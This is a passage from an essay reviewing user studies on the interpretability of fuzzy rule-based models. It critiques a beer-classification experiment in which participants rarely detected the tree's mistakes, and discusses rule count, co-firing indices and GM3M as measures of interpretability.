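In *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations* (2024), Fernández, Gámez and colleagues tested whether people could notice a fuzzy model's mistakes. The model was a fuzzy decision tree that sorts beers into eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength. Each path through the tree is a rule, and all the rules that fire vote on the style.

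The model had most of the features that defenders of fuzzy systems recommend. It used only three inputs, each with four or five terms, and experts had defined the fuzzy sets. The readers were also unusually well prepared. All 26 were computer scientists with postgraduate degrees, recruited through mailing lists for researchers in fuzzy systems.

Each participant judged four classifications as correct, incorrect or doubtful. They saw a picture of the tree with the active branches highlighted and an explanation in words. The standard explanation might be that a beer is a stout because its colour is "Brown/Black" and its strength is "Session/Standard" ("session" means weak beer). The enriched explanation adds which of these values are usual for the style and which aren't. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people, with 13 in each group.

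| Tree's answer | Explanation | Judged correct | Doubtful | Judged incorrect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with high confidence | Standard | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0:59 |
| Right, with high confidence | Enriched | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1:24 |
| Right, with low confidence | Standard | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0:50 |
| Right, with low confidence | Enriched | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1:06 |
| Wrong, with high confidence | Standard | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1:06 |
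| Wrong, with high confidence | Enriched | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1:11 |
| Wrong, with low confidence | Standard | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0:29 |
| Wrong, with low confidence | Enriched | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1:22 |

Fernández and colleagues conclude that the enriched explanations took longer to read but helped people detect errors. The evidence that they helped is weak. Readers of the enriched version recognised a wrong answer five times out of 26, compared with twice for the standard version, and the paper reports no significance test.

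More strikingly, few people in either group noticed the mistakes. For each kind of wrong answer, 16 of the 26 participants judged it correct, and 15 did so for the right answer with low confidence. Apart from the easy case, they could hardly tell the tree's mistakes from its correct answers. Even so, 17 agreed that the information they had seen was useful for the task.

The participants may still have understood the tree, because some mistakes may have been impossible to detect from the information on the screen. If a porter has the colour and strength of a typical stout, even a clear explanation will only show why "stout" is a sensible answer. The participants knew about fuzzy systems but not necessarily about beer, and a brewer might have done better. The study also didn't compare fuzzy trees with another kind of model, so it doesn't show that they are worse.

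The wording of the explanations may have made the task harder. The stout example merges two rules, one for brown beers of standard strength and one for black beers of session strength, into a shorter explanation. The merged sentence also seems to cover brown beers of session strength, which neither rule covers. The study describes brown colour and session strength as typical of porter, so merging the rules hid a distinction that a reader might have needed.

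### What a rule count can stand in for

According to Alonso and colleagues, the number of rules is the most widely used index of interpretability for fuzzy systems, though researchers haven't agreed on a universal index. They recommend using objective measures to compare models and subjective ones to adapt a model to a particular user.

The alien studies support using the count as a measure of reading time, at least for up to ten crisp rules. If a designer can remove two rules out of ten without losing accuracy, readers will probably save a few seconds each time they use the model. The evidence that they will also make fewer mistakes is much weaker, since only one of the two studies found such an effect. The beer and apartment experiments don't suggest that a small model is enough to make people notice its errors. Rule length is an even less reliable guide to whether people will believe a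 rule, because they sometimes find longer rules more plausible.

In systems that average the outputs of their rules, the number of rules that fire together may matter more to a reader than the total number. Alonso and colleagues describe an index that measures how often rules fire together. If only two of a model's 40 rules apply to any one case, the user may have less to work out than with a model whose eight rules all apply at once. This seems plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

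None of these studies gave readers the same fuzzy model before and after tuning, either. They therefore don't show how much a word's meaning can change before people misread the rules, or whether scores such as GM3M or distinguishability would predict this. The fan example shows why a single score may not be enough. The tuned "warm" that scored 0.66 on GM3M peaks at 27 °C and reaches zero at 33 °C. At 27 °C, someone who still relies on the old meaning will expect a fan speed of 50 and would hardly notice that the tuned fan runs at about 48. At 33 °C, the same person will expect 80, but the fan will run at 90.

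An experiment could give two groups the same printed rules and ask them to predict the fan's speed at several temperatures. The rules would use the original curves for one group and the tuned curves for the other. If the second group made larger errors, the difference would measure how much the tuning had reduced readers' understanding.
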